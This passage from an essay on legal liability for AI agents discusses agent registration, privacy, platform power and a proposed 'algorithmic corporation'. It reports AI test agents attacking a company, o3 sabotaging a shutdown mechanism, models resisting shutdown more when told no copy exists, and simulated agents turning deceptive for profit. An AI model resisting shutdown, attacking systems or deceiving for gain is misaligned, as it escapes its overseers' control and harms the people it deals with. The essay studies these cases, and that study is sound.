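Voluntary identifiers barely help here because they identify the two companies that everyone could already find. The caterer's claim against those companies is weak, since they were also cheated and their bidding rules were ordinary. Compulsory identifiers help much more, mainly because they give the auction site a reason to turn the third agent away.

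The site could also hold each payment temporarily. OpenAI needed a week to recognise its own agents' attack, so a hold of one or two days might be too short to catch a complicated fraud. A longer hold would cost honest sellers money. The price pause is cheaper and would prevent about four fifths of the caterer's loss, but it wouldn't recover the rest.

### Agents that never register

Arbel and colleagues expect many businesses to prefer registered agents, but doubt this will be enough. Some people harmed by an agent never chose to deal with it, such as a pedestrian hit by an automated vehicle. A dishonest agent can also lie about its identity, and some businesses prefer anonymous customers or would rather not ask who they are. The law would therefore need to require agents to present credentials and businesses to check them. A business that didn't check could share liability for the harm,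 so the caterer might be able to collect from the auction site.

Registration can restrain agents that need someone's consent, such as a seller's or a cloud host's, but it does much less to stop an intruder. It wouldn't have prevented the July attack, because a hacker doesn't wait for its target to check a credential. If OpenAI had made its test systems sign all outgoing traffic, Hugging Face might have traced the attack sooner. Rules for agents that trade in public also tend to miss agents that a company or army uses only internally.

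### Privacy and control by platforms

A registry could reveal a great deal about people who have done nothing wrong. If an agent uses the same identifier everywhere, shops can combine their records and learn what its owner buys, reads and asks about. Arbel and colleagues answer that a shop would see only a valid credential, and that investigators could obtain the owner's name through a legal process, as they can with a bank card. But Arbel and colleagues also want owners to identify themselves when they register, and changes of ownership to be recorded publicly. A shop could then look up the owner's name unless the registry restricted access.

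An owner could protect their privacy by using a different identifier at each shop, but then a shop couldn't see that the same agent had cheated someone elsewhere. A reasonable compromise would be to require full identification for large payments or dangerous equipment and very little for small purchases.

Whoever issues the identifiers also gains power. AI and payment companies wrote most of the protocols above, and they could favour their own agents or charge rivals for recognition. Amazon's dispute with Perplexity shows that a platform can have both safety and commercial reasons to exclude an agent. A public registry would reduce this danger but would give the government a list of people's agents and a means of disabling them.

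### Copies, and whether penalties work

Arbel and colleagues go beyond identifying owners and propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which people would own and AI agents would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. This would be a smaller legal change than it sounds, because Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise organisations governed partly through software.

The proposal is meant to make penalties deter AI systems that can be copied. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, and a legal system that always blames Anna. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If the twins care only that one of them succeeds, Anna will gladly take the blame. To deter, a penalty has to fall on everything that shares the goal, which could be one copy, a thousand copies or a group of different models.

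Experiments suggest that at least some models may behave as though the survival of a copy matters. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when researchers told them that no other copy existed.

An A-corp doesn't have to settle this because it keeps all its agents' resources in one place. A fine leaves it less money for computing, whichever copy caused the harm. The agents in charge then have a reason to limit what the others can do, and A-corps that choose badly should eventually run out of money.

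But selection helps only if dishonesty is unprofitable. Ruan cites a simulated economy called La Serenissima in which 31.4% of agents became deceptive during crises and gained wealth 234% faster than honest ones. If real markets rewarded deception like that, the A-corps that survived would be the best deceivers. Limited liability, which Arbel and colleagues favour, could also leave some A-corps without enough assets to pay damages, though courts could pursue the owners of underfunded ones.

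It is also uncertain whether agents would respond to legal penalties. Arbel and colleagues argue that agents needn't feel fear or pain to be deterred, since an agent that adjusts its plans to obstacles and costs should also adjust them to fines. Zhang and Shang's energy experiment gives this some support, since its agents responded to the consequences of running out of energy. However, those agents faced an immediate loss under simple rules, whereas a court might impose a fine years later.

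Fines work better on a persistent agent with lasting goals and its own money than on one that stops when its task is done. If such a short-lived agent keeps nothing, the threat of a later fine has to work through its owner, who will still be there to pay. The A-corp is an awkward safety measure because it gives agents property so that the law has something to take away, and this could make self-funding agents more common. Arbel and colleagues reply that agents would seek resources anyway, and that courts can seize registered assets more easily than hidden ones.
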